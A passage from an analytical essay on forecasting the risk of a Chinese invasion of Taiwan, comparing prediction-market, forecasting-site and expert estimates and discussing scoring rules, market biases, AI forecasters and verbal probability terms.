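People often give much the same probability for a short period as for a long one, a habit psychologists call scope insensitivity. This does not explain the gap between RAND and Metaculus, because correcting for it would widen the gap. A forecaster who pays too little attention to the period will give too high a probability for six months and too low a one for ten years, so the correction would lower RAND's annual rate and raise Metaculus's.

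Two other questions in RAND's archive suggest that the habit is real. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Chinese People's Liberation Army (PLA) seize control of any Taiwanese-occupied* (2021) asked whether China would take an island such as Pratas or Itu Aba in the South China Sea before 1 July 2021. When the question closed on 19 June, with 12 days left, the crowd forecast was 2%. Taken literally, 2% over 12 days is equivalent to 46% a year, which hardly anyone can have believed.

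The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Chinese security or paramilitary forces take possession of any island* (2022) covered every island Taiwan holds, including Kinmen and Matsu, and required China to keep control for 24 hours, with a deadline of 1 April 2023. The last crowd forecast before the question closed was still 1%, although China had almost no time left to seize an island.

Some of those forecasts were probably old ones that people had forgotten to lower. A crowd's forecast can be 1% even when the event has become practically impossible. RAND's 1% for the six months from late 2025 may therefore be partly a floor, and it doesn't help much in telling whether the forecasters really thought the probability was 0.3% or 1.5%.

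Metaculus forecasters seem to have adjusted better for the length of the period, at least near a deadline. Their 0.4% forecast for the last weeks of 2025 converts to a lower annual rate than their forecast for the following two years. People who ignored the length of the period would have given those last weeks a higher annual rate.

### Why four cents need not mean 4%

The most predictable problem with prices is interest. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if China invades costs four cents and has five months left. A trader who thinks this is too expensive can spend 96 cents on the "no" side, which pays a dollar if there is no invasion. But the trader has to leave that money on the exchange for five months, while in a safe investment returning 4% a year it would grow to 97.6 cents.

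Buying "no" is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of no invasion is above 97.6%, so the chance of an invasion has to be below 2.4%. A trader who is sure that the true figure is 3% will look at the four-cent price, agree that it is too high, and leave it alone. For a yearly return r and t years to the deadline, the lowest probability that fits a price is:

lowest probability = 1 − (1 − price) × (1 + r)^t

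The effect is large when stated as an annual rate because it builds up over time, as the risk does. If investors can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract on an impossible event might still trade at a price that implies a 3.8% annual risk. A true risk of 1% a year could look like 4.8%, and a true risk of 6.5% like 10.1%. Someone who treats a long-dated price as a probability could therefore mistake a risk at the bottom of the published range for one near the top.

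Interest can cause errors no larger than these. It explains why nobody pushes a high price down, but someone must still be willing to pay it.

Polymarket pays a 4% annual reward on holdings in certain markets "to keep long-term pricing accurate". In March 2026 it listed 13 eligible events, including the 2028 US presidential election and whether Xi would leave office before 2027, but none concerned Taiwan, so the full adjustment could apply to the Taiwan contracts. It would lower the implied annual probability from 12% to 8.7% for the end-of-2026 contract at its April price, and from 9.3% to 5.7% for the end-of-2027 contract at its July price.

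Fees, which can also keep traders from correcting a price, don't seem to matter here. Struct lists no fees for the end-of-2026 contract. Polymarket charged no trading fees until January 2026, when it introduced them for crypto and sports, according to Sacra's *Polymarket at $375M/year*.

Some buyers may want insurance, which would push the price above the probability. A company that depends on Taiwanese chips would lose heavily in a war, so it might sensibly pay nine cents for a contract it thinks has a 5% chance of paying out. But with about $950,000 available to trade against, the market is far too small to protect a large company. Doubt about whether a cryptocurrency exchange would pay promptly during a war between major powers pushes the price down.

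### Do traders overpay for long shots?

Gamblers have long tended to overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern economists call the favourite–longshot bias. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) tests for it in 588 million Polymarket trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. The paper compares what buyers paid for contracts with what the contracts paid out, assuming every buyer held until the contract resolved.

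Across the whole exchange, the return on purchases below ten cents depends on how the trades are averaged. These purchases lost 6.3% if every market counts equally and 19.3% if every dollar does, though the second estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could be a small gain. If related markets, such as those on all the candidates in one election, are first combined into a single event, the purchases gained 4.1%. Sports markets showed no sign of the usual bias.

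The result was clearer for politics, the category closest to a question about Taiwan. Contracts bought below ten cents lost 16% with markets weighted equally and 46% with dollars weighted equally, and both losses were too large to attribute to chance. At a 46% loss, contracts bought for nine cents would pay out about 4.9% of the time. Applying the two losses to Polymarket's nine-cent price in April 2026 lowers the annual rate from 12% to between 6.6% and 10.3%.

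Heavy trading does not seem to prevent long shots from being overpriced either. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe divided purchases into four groups by how much money had already changed hands in the market, long shots lost 29% in the busiest group and between 4% and 7% in the others. The $25 million traded on the end-of-2026 contract is therefore no reason to assume that its price is accurate.

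Subtracting both the interest effect and the longshot loss would be a mistake. The study's returns don't account for how long buyers waited, so some of the measured loss could itself be due to interest. But interest is unlikely to be the main cause across the exchange, because losses were larger in the groups of Polymarket markets where betting against a long shot ties up less cash.

A deeper problem is that, over three and a half years, a study of this kind covers thousands of ordinary political events but few or no great-power wars. Buyers of every completed contract on an invasion of Taiwan lost their whole stake, which would very probably have happened whether the true risk was 1% or 6.5% a year. The average for political contracts is a reasonable guide to how traders treat cheap contracts, but it can't show that they overpay for this one.

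Neither adjustment explains why Polymarket's April prices implied a higher annual rate for June than for December. Interest lowers all three rates by a similar amount, to about 14% for the June deadline, 11% for September and 9% for December. If the December price was right and the risk was spread evenly over time, the June contract should have cost 2.8 cents instead of four. Traders who think of both as "a small chance" and don't convert the prices to annual rates would produce this pattern, and a possible profit of about a cent per contract gives others little reason to correct it.

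### Surveys and public warnings

Survey results also depend on who is asked. Kavanagh surveyed experts for Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, and reported that they largely thought China unlikely to invade. In the Atlantic Council's survey, most respondents expected an attempt within ten years. Organisations that recruit their own respondents tend to reach people they already know, and two think tanks' mailing lists may have few people in common.

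A survey's answer categories can also make a disagreement look larger or smaller than it is. A respondent who puts the annual risk at 1% and another who puts it at 6.5% could both call an invasion within ten years "unlikely", or disagree that it will happen, because even the higher rate comes to just under 50% over the decade. But a respondent whose estimate rises from 6% to 7% a year may switch from "disagree" to "agree", because the ten-year probability rises from 46% to 52%.

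Kavanagh says the experts disagree with political and military leaders, who in her account have exaggerated the possibility of an invasion. The Stimson Center (2025) goes further, arguing that many politicians, defence leaders and commentators with ties to the arms industry treat an invasion as inevitable mainly to justify their policies and budgets. This accusation is hard to test from outside, because an official who sincerely expected a war would request the same budget.

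Fear of blame may influence forecasts as much as money does. An admiral who warns of a war that never comes can credit the precautions, as Davidson did, but one who calls the risk negligible shortly before a war will be blamed for the mistake. Diplomats who speak to investors have a reason to sound calm, because an alarming remark can do economic damage the same day. We should therefore expect admirals to sound more worried than diplomats even if they have read the same intelligence and reached the same conclusion.

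Public figures who seem to contradict each other about Taiwan may all be giving their honest views, but about different periods. At a constant risk of 5% a year, an invasion next year is unlikely, but the chance of one within ten years is about 40%. In October 2026, the Straits Times reported that US officials considered an invasion unlikely before 2028. That is compatible with most of the warnings other officials have given about the 2030s.

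### How much disagreement is left

Two fairly modest adjustments remove most of the gap between Polymarket and Metaculus. Polymarket's April 2026 price implied 12% a year. Adjusting for interest lowers that to 8.7%, and removing a 2% annual chance of an attack on the outlying islands alone lowers it to 6.8%. Metaculus's forecast for the same period, made five months earlier, was 4.9%. Both adjustments are rough, and the one for interest is the maximum, but together they reduce the ratio between the two forecasts from about two and a half to less than one and a half.

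Some forecasts differ widely even with the same resolution rule and deadline. In April 2026, Manifold's market, which resolves according to Metaculus's decision, stood at 35% for an invasion before 2030, or about 11% a year. When it was at about 33%, a team of three AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 posted a comment that 10% to 15%, or about 3% to 4% a year, was easier to defend. Their reasons included Xi's purges, the cost of a war and doubts about China's landing fleet. They also suspected that traders were confusing a full-scale invasion with a major crisis over Taiwan, so part of the gap may come from how people read the question.

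The clearest example of people disagreeing about the same event comes from Sentinel, a group of forecasters who publish bulletins on global risks. Another comment on Manifold quotes their 2025 forecast of an attempted invasion by 2030, which was 43%, with individual answers from 20% to 70%. They all answered the same question with the same deadline, and no price or interest rate was involved. Their answers are equivalent to annual rates from about 4.5% to 22%, a fivefold difference. An average doesn't show this spread, so the averages from different websites can move closer together after adjustment while the people on each site still disagree widely.

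The other large disagreement is over blockades, where Metaculus's forecasters gave at least four times the probability that RAND's did for the same six months. Asking RAND's forecasters about a blockade alone, and about 2030 as well as the next half-year, could help explain the difference. That is no longer possible on the same site, because the RAND Forecasting Initiative has ended and only its archive remains.

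## Could anyone show that 1% or 6.5% was right?

Suppose two forecasters agree on the event and the deadline, but one says 1% a year and the other says 6.5%. Both expect 2027 to pass without an invasion, the first with a probability of 99% and the second with 93.5%. If it does, the outcome favours the lower figure only slightly, by a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.935, or about 1.06 to 1.

If the two rates stay constant, the ratios for successive years multiply. The last column below assumes that one of the two figures is right and that an observer initially thought them equally likely.

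| Years without an invasion | Evidence for 1% over 6.5% | Probability that 1% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |
| 5 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 10 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 20 | 3.1 to 1 | 76% |
| 40 | 9.8 to 1 | 91% |

Forty years without an invasion would run until the mid-2060s, when Xi Jinping would be over 110. Few people who give 6.5% for 2027 mean that the same rate will apply under whoever governs China then, so those forty years would not test their claim.

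An invasion would be much stronger evidence. If it came next year, it would favour 6.5% over 1% by 6.5 to 1, and the observer who started at even odds would move to 87% for the higher figure. That wouldn't rule out 1%, because events with a 1% chance do happen. It also wouldn't show that 6.5% was right, because it would favour 30% over 6.5% by 4.6 to 1. And if the invasion came after 33 quiet years, the whole record would fit 1% and 6.5% about equally well.

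### Scoring the two forecasts

In symbols, the Brier score is (f − x)², where f is the forecast and x is 1 for an invasion and 0 for none. If the true probability is q, the expected score is:

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The q(1 − q) term comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The (f − q)² term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. If the true rate is 6.5%, a forecaster who says 1% should expect a penalty of 0.055², or about 0.003 a year, on top of the 0.061 that a forecaster who says 6.5% should expect.

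Even if the true annual probability is 6.5%, a forecast of 1% would score better in more than nine years out of ten. Distinguishing the two by their scores would take about 320 independent forecasts of this kind. At that number, the expected gap between their average scores is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck.

For comparison, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, built a test for AI forecasters from 1,417 questions about past events, and it can detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score. A penalty of 0.003 is smaller than that. (A test made up only of rare events would need fewer questions, because scores on them vary less.)

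The logarithmic score is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. As with the Brier score, lower is better.

| | Says 1% | Says 6.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no invasion | 0.0001 | 0.0042 |
| Brier score, invasion | 0.980 | 0.874 |
| Logarithmic score, no invasion | 0.010 | 0.067 |
| Logarithmic score, invasion | 4.61 | 2.73 |

If the true annual rate is 6.5%, a forecast of 1% raises the expected logarithmic penalty by 28% and the expected Brier penalty by 5%. The Brier penalty rises by 0.003 a year, the same amount as for a forecast of 6.5% when the true rate is 1%. The logarithmic penalty rises by 0.068 a year when the forecast understates the risk and by 0.038 when it overstates it.

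This is why Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes. But it can't speed up the test. In a year without an invasion, the two logarithmic scores differ by the logarithm of 1.06, so evidence favoring 1% by 10 to 1 still takes about 40 such years. Tetlock and colleagues likewise argue that nobody will ever know whether the true annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller, because history ran only once.

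### Judging the forecasters instead

An indirect approach is to trust the Taiwan estimate of a forecaster who is well calibrated on other questions. Calibration is much easier to test than the Taiwan estimate itself. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated events and the true probability is 6.5%, the chance that no more than one happens is only about 1%, so we would almost certainly detect the mistake. A busy forecasting site could collect 100 such questions in a few years. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive holds 298 scored questions, though only some concern events that unlikely.

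Market prices can be checked against a far larger sample. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe had about 100 million Polymarket purchases below ten cents with known outcomes. Across all these purchases, the contracts paid out 0.23 percentage points less often than their prices implied, which produced the 19.3% loss mentioned earlier. Those figures imply an average price of about 1.2 cents and a winning rate of about 1.0%. The margin of error runs from prices 0.55 points too high to 0.09 points too low. If every market counts equally, regardless of how much people spent on it, prices were 0.24 points too low. Either way, the prices of these contracts were close to the right probability on average, and the risks were clearly below 6.5%.

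However, two-thirds of all purchases on the exchange were in cryptocurrency markets, where similar questions come up repeatedly. Prices were much less accurate for political long shots. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices with outcomes on Polymarket and on Kalshi, an exchange regulated in the United States, and found that political prices on both were too close to 50%, so unlikely political events happened less often than their prices suggested.

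Le measures the error with a slope, which corrects a price when multiplied by the logarithm of the price's odds. A slope of 1 leaves the price unchanged. For political contracts with more than a month to run, the slope on Kalshi was 1.73. On Polymarket, the slope for political contracts averaged 1.45 over all the horizons Le could measure reliably.

The Kalshi slope turns the nine-cent price of April 2026 for an invasion by the end of that year into a probability of 1.8%, and the Polymarket slope turns it into 3.4%. As annual rates, these are 2.5% and 4.6%, compared with 12% before correction. Both calculations leave out a second term, the intercept, which Le says a full correction needs. Even so, switching between two slopes from the same paper moves the annual rate across a good part of the disputed range of 1% to 6.5%.

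Le also excluded prices below five cents, so the results don't directly cover a contract at one cent. The slopes varied widely by type of political question, from 0.54 for contracts about the Trump administration at one horizon to 4.02 for governors' races at another, and it isn't clear that either slope would apply to contracts about a war.

### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Long-range forecasts about borders are a closer match. In 1997, Tetlock asked 34 people, including nine specialists in border disputes and secessions, about 40 possible changes, one of them involving China and Taiwan. The deadlines were 5, 10 and 25 years away. By 2022, when Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers, nine of the 40 changes had happened, including one between Russia and Ukraine.

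The forecasters' record does show that people have some skill at telling dangerous disputes from safer ones a generation ahead. Over 25 years, the non-specialists gave an average probability of 41% to the changes that happened and 14% to those that didn't, about a threefold difference. These are roughly equivalent to 2.1% and 0.6% a year. Their Brier score over that period was 0.15, where lower is better. Someone who knew in advance that 23% of the changes would happen and assigned that probability to each would have scored 0.17.

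It doesn't follow that they got the probability right for any one dispute. Over five years, 10% of the changes happened, about three percentage points more than they had forecast on average. But on a parallel set of questions about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, five-year forecasts were about two points too high. Since the error doesn't carry over from one subject to another, it isn't a good reason to raise low estimates for Taiwan.

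Specialists did better than others on nuclear weapons questions, with an average Brier score of 0.03 against 0.06 (lower is better), but they did no better on border questions. There were only nine border specialists, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support deferring to experts on territorial disputes when estimating the probability of an invasion of Taiwan.

The scale was also crude. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10% and were told to answer zero if their estimate was closer to zero than to 10%. Zero made up 65% of their answers. A rate of 1% a year comes to 4.9% over five years, so it would have been rounded to zero, while 6.5% a year would have been rounded to 30%. The scale could therefore distinguish 1% a year from 6.5%, but not from 0.1%.

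A single event can overturn a good record on forecasting rare events. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 5% to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. No such use occurred, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then rescored everyone as if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, and the specialists came out worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Forecasters who give very low numbers for Taiwan likewise score best every year until an invasion happens.

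A later tournament, which began in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters, tested more directly whether accurate forecasters lean one way on large risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds no correlation between their accuracy on the first 38 questions to be settled and their views on catastrophes this century, so their accuracy on those questions was no guide to whether the optimists or the pessimists were right.

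Individual participants also did no better than a rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. For a landing on Taiwan's main island, that rule means forecasting 0%, which would have earned a perfect score every year since 1950.

### How forecasters did before the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the nearest thing to a test of invasion forecasts. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reports that the crowd's forecast for an invasion in 2022 rose from 35% on 12 December to 52% on 18 January, 65% on 12 February, 75% a week later and 89% on 22 February, just before the attack.

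RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) had stricter rules, requiring at least 50,000 Russian troops to enter. Its 174 forecasters also finished at 89%. Traders on a smaller market, Insight Prediction, were at 78% on the eve of the war, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) quotes its founder's apology: "They were right and we were wrong." The apology is too harsh, because giving 78% to an event that then happened is hardly a failure, and the invasion favours the 89% forecast over the 78% one by only 1.14 to 1.

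These records begin late in Russia's build-up. When RAND's question opened on 10 December 2021, Ukrainian officials had already counted more than 90,000 Russian troops near the border, and American intelligence had reported plans for an attack with 175,000. The forecasts show that crowds can interpret a visible build-up in the last ten weeks, but they can't settle the equivalent of today's Taiwan question, which is whether the right annual figure for Ukraine in 2019 was 1% or 6.5%. A forecaster could have given 1% a year in 2019 and 89% in February 2022 and been well calibrated both times.

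Forecasters with good track records can also be wrong about an invasion. The forum post *Predicting a global catastrophe* describes an acquaintance who lived in Russia, understood its politics deeply and had an excellent record on Metaculus, but was confidently wrong about the invasion of Ukraine until the day before it began. We can't judge from one anecdote how common this was.

### Testing AI systems on past crises

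AI forecasters could in principle ease the shortage of cases, because a researcher can test a model on thousands of old crises in an afternoon. But the model's training data may include how those crises ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes this leakage as a persistent problem in tests on geopolitical events, and cites evidence that telling a model to ignore the outcome doesn't reliably work. Liptay and colleagues have their AI agents search a frozen collection of 15 million documents, which keeps later news out of the search but can't remove anything a model learned in training.

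*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether two language models could predict if deaths in a country's armed conflict would rise more than 30% above their recent level within 30 days. The models received only the country's name and the dates. For four countries that the English-language press covers heavily (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o answered "no" in all 120 cases. It was right 115 times and missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model that used only recent figures on violence caught all five but also raised about 17 false alarms.

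Both language models were far behind the best available by late 2026, so their failure is weak evidence about current systems. Nemkova also asked for yes-or-no answers, so the test didn't measure whether a model could tell small probabilities apart. A model that put the chance at 1% and one that put it at 20% should both have answered "no". Still, the 96% accuracy came entirely from answering "no", which shows that high accuracy on rare events is not enough to demonstrate forecasting skill.

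### Forecasts that have already expired

Some forecasts about Taiwan have passed their end dates. Six superforecasters, whose work Chivers reported in 2021, gave a median probability of 14% to a conflict with at least 100 deaths before 2026. No such conflict happened. If 14% was exactly right, the chance of that outcome was about six in seven. The individual forecasts ranged from 8% to 23%. The outcome was 1.2 times as likely under the lowest forecast as under the highest (0.92/0.77), which is hardly any reason to change one's opinion of any of the six forecasters.

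Other expired forecasts provide even less evidence. The crowd on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site gave a 5% chance of an invasion by the end of May 2021. None occurred, which favours a 1% forecast over theirs by only 1.04 to 1. International relations scholars polled in 2023 gave a median estimate in the 10% to 19% band for a use of force within a year, so they also thought a year without one was more likely.

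A peaceful year is stronger evidence against a forecast that war was nearly certain. General Minihan gave no percentage with his gut feeling about a war in 2025, but if he meant 90%, one peaceful year favours a 1% forecast over his by 0.99/0.10, or 9.9 to 1. It would take about 40 peaceful years to favour 1% over 6.5% as strongly.

Robert O'Brien's two warnings that an invasion could come within two years, which von Sydow dates to 2021 and 2023, are vaguer. If O'Brien meant an even chance each time, the four years without an invasion that followed were 3.8 times as likely at a rate of 1% a year as under his warnings.

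None of this favors an estimate of 1% over one of 6.5%. Forecasters at both numbers expected 2025 to be peaceful, so Minihan's error supports them almost equally. People who cite a string of failed war predictions as evidence that the risk is negligible are comparing 1% with 90% and ignoring the estimates in between.

A few bold forecasts have not yet reached their deadlines. Oriana Skylar Mastro's "100% chance of some sort of use of force" within five years of 2022 is the only one that a quiet period could refute outright, because it rules out any chance that force won't be used. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty would be infinite. Her wording is loose enough, though, that people might dispute whether a violent coast guard boarding counts. Matt Pottinger's forecast of a better than even chance of an invasion runs until 2033. If there is no invasion by then, the ten years will favour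 an estimate of 1% a year over an even chance by only 1.8 to 1.

### Some numbers are already hard to defend

Although the same arithmetic can't separate 1% from 6.5%, it does provide strong evidence against much higher rates. At 30% a year, the chance of no invasion in the 13 years from 2013 to 2025 was 1%. That outcome was 43 times as likely at 6.5% a year as at 30%, and 91 times as likely at 1% as at 30%. These figures leave out all the years before 2013, Xi's first full year in power.

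The evidence still favours 6.5% over 30% by more than 4 to 1 if we count only the five years from 2021, on the grounds that China has only recently become strong enough to invade. At 30% a year, the chance of no invasion in those five years would be 17%. Someone defending 30% would have to argue that the danger began even more recently, and a few more years without an invasion would make that hard to maintain too.

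Forecasts of events that would come before an invasion, such as a partial mobilisation or an attempt to stop ships, may offer a faster test of the lower figures. Two people who differ sixfold about an invasion should also differ about these earlier steps. Suppose the 6.5% forecaster gives some such step a 20% chance each year and the 1% forecaster gives it 4%. Each year without one would then favour the 1% forecast by 0.96/0.80, or 1.2 to 1, and the evidence would reach 10 to 1 in about 13 years instead of 40. If a step did occur, it would immediately favour the 6.5% forecast by 5 to 1.

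The loser could always say afterwards that the step had little to do with invasion. To make that harder, Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival camps choose the tests together and state in advance how much each result should change their views. Reviewers would then mark down anyone who refused to change their views as agreed.

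## When does a single figure mislead, and when is precision useful?

A single figure misleads when it is more exact than the evidence behind it allows, which is called false precision. Nobody has ruled out an annual probability of 5% or 8%, but a reader could think so from a forecast of 6.5%. That rate, for 2028 and 2029, came from two whole-number Metaculus forecasts, 20% for an invasion before 2028 and 30% for one before 2030. If Metaculus rounded both, the unrounded rate could have been anything from 5.8% to 7.1%. Moving each forecast by one percentage point would have given 5.2% (from 21% and 29%) or 7.7% (from 19% and 31%). Hardly anyone can tell a 20% risk of war from a 21% one, so the ".5" contains no information about China.

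Listeners may also take an unusual number as a sign of expertise. Someone who says "6.5%" when most people would say "5%" or "10%" sounds as if they have measured something. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes an online quiz he ran in which more than 5,000 people put percentages on phrases such as "likely". More than half of the answers were multiples of ten, and almost a third ended in five.

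A figure given alone also leaves out the event, the period and the assumptions behind it. A rate of just under 7% a year could come from Laplace's rule counted from 2013, from the frequency of China's wars against any opponent since 1949, or from reading Pottinger's ten-year forecast as an even chance. These agree only by coincidence. The 6.7% that Laplace's rule gives from 2013 and the 1.3% it gives from 1950 differ only in whether the decades before Xi count, but without that explanation they look like two measurements, one of which must be wrong.

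A figure of 1% a year can mislead because people may round it to zero, though it amounts to almost a one in ten chance over a decade. Small differences also matter more at this end of the scale, because going from 1% to 2% doubles the risk. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's consensus was 0.33% in November 2023 and 0.50% when that run of the question closed. The extra digits were worth publishing because rounding to whole percentages would have turned these figures into 0% and 1%.

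### What rounding costs

Many analysts avoid numbers because they fear false precision. The US National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". If numbers contain no more information than words, replacing them with vaguer estimates should do no harm, and might even help by making overconfident people's estimates less extreme.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In the tournament, 1,832 volunteers answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers divided the 0–100% scale into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and compared the Brier scores before and after.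 They used seven bins to imitate the seven probability terms in US intelligence reports, three to imitate "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and two to imitate phrases such as "we assess", which indicate only that the analyst thinks something is probably true. Forecasts on the same question aren't independent, so the researchers averaged the scores for each question and used a sample size of 380.

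The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became.

| Forecasts rounded to | Everyone | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven bins, as US agencies define them | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three bins | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two bins | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses are so high partly because their scores were already very good, which makes a small loss large in proportion. For everyone else, using seven well-defined terms barely reduced accuracy. The study is therefore strong evidence against "we assess" and three-level scales, but much weaker evidence against a careful vocabulary of seven terms, unless the forecaster is exceptionally good. An hour's training in probability predicted who gained from precision, while education and numeracy did not.

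The Taiwan estimates are at the bottom of the scale, where the results were mixed. With seven equal bins, the lowest runs from 0% to 14%, so 1% and 6.5% both become about 7%. Rounding forecasts in this bin made the superforecasters' Brier scores 86% worse on average. For all forecasters, it made scores 3.4% worse on average but slightly better on the typical question, and under logarithmic scoring it improved both measures. Many people had apparently been too sure that unlikely events wouldn't happen, and moving their forecasts up to 7% reduced the heavy penalty they faced when one did. The difference between 1% and 7% is therefore probably meaningful in a superforecaster's forecast but may not be in an ordinary participant's.

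This finding probably does not carry over to forecasts of an invasion several years away. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues checked that easy calls near the deadline did not produce the result, and found much the same pattern at shorter and longer horizons within the tournament. But none of the questions ran for several years, and the researchers say their data can't describe forecasts that do. Participants also learned the outcomes of many questions within months, while nobody has had that kind of feedback on forecasts of invasions ten years ahead. The study therefore supports precision more on RAND's six-month question than on Metaculus's question about 2035.

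Officials might differ from the tournament's volunteers too. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes a long dispute over whether national security officials are overconfident or underconfident. Many political psychologists believe they are overconfident. The opposing view is that they are underconfident because their profession discourages risky judgments. Rounding their estimates towards the middle would help only if they are overconfident.

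*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* reports experiments in which national security professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who read probabilities expressed in words. But when the professionals made the estimates themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the weaker forecasters. These results suggest that false precision is a greater danger to people who produce estimates than to those who read them.

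### Why words don't solve the problem

Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* uses an American intelligence estimate from 1951 to show how vague wording can mislead leaders. Analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia should be considered a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of intelligence analysis as a profession, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". He took this to mean that the odds were favourable.

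The phrases people use about Taiwan are no clearer. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulated the answers of 5,174 people who took Kucharski's quiz, most of them British or American and highly educated. The last column leaves out the highest tenth and the lowest tenth of the answers.

| Phrase | Median answer | Range of the middle 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% |
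| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |

Linda Jakobson's description of a conflict in 2021 as "highly unlikely" fits both a 1% and a 6.5% probability. The typical person in this quiz would have taken Robert O'Brien's warning that an invasion could happen within two years to mean a 40% chance.

Reassuring words can still suggest a high risk. In October 2026, American officials called an invasion before 2028 unlikely. A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 20% would have inferred a risk of about 16% a year, more than three times the rate that Metaculus forecasters gave for 2026 and 2027.

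US intelligence agencies try to prevent such misunderstandings by defining their terms. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as ICD 203, defines "almost no chance" as 1% to 5%, "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%, "unlikely" as 20% to 45% and "roughly even chance" as 45% to 55%. Estimates of 1% and 6.5% therefore fall into different categories, but the right term also depends on the period the estimate covers.

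| Constant annual risk | Over one year | Over five years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost no chance | Almost no chance | Very unlikely |
| 6.5% | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Roughly even chance |

Other organisations define the same words differently. The UN's climate panel uses "unlikely" for anything from 0% to 33%, according to *Words or Numbers?* (2025), an experiment that compared verbal and numerical expressions of uncertainty. So a 10% risk is "unlikely" to a climate scientist and "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst.

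Definitions help only if readers see them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people, mostly Australians, sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. The researchers scored each answer by dividing its overlap with the official range by the total span of the two ranges. An answer of 1% to 15% for "very unlikely" would score 53%, because it shares 10 percentage points with the official range of 5% to 20% and the two together span 19.

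When people saw only the words, the average overlap was 32%, and they matched "unlikely" least well. A link to a table of definitions raised the average to 39%, because about half of those who had the link never clicked on it. Putting the numbers in brackets after the phrase raised it to 66%. An official who wants to call an invasion unlikely should therefore include a figure, for example "unlikely (about 5% by the end of 2027)".

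### Likelihood and confidence

The American directive distinguishes an event's likelihood from the analyst's confidence in the basis for judging it. It bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

Analysts also confuse probability with confidence. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence officers, criticizes the original 2007 directive because it never defined confidence levels, so agencies set different criteria. The paper calls it nonsensical to write "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and then state low confidence in that judgment.

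In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) recounts that Hayden was practically sure the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, but had low confidence because analysts could not find the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike. Hayden's statement makes sense if confidence means how much direct evidence there is, since background knowledge can make someone nearly certain even when direct evidence is limited.

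Friedman and Zeckhauser split confidence into three questions: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ, and how far new information might move the estimate. The answers can differ even when the probability is the same. In their example, two doctors think a patient is unlikely to have a rare disease, one simply because it is rare and the other after running a battery of tests. A 1% forecast for Taiwan based on Laplace's rule is like the first doctor's opinion, while a 1% forecast for the next few months from someone who had searched satellite images of China's ports and found no invasion fleet would be like the second's.

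### What a range can mean

Adding a range seems an obvious way to avoid false precision, but "1% to 6.5%" can describe several different things.

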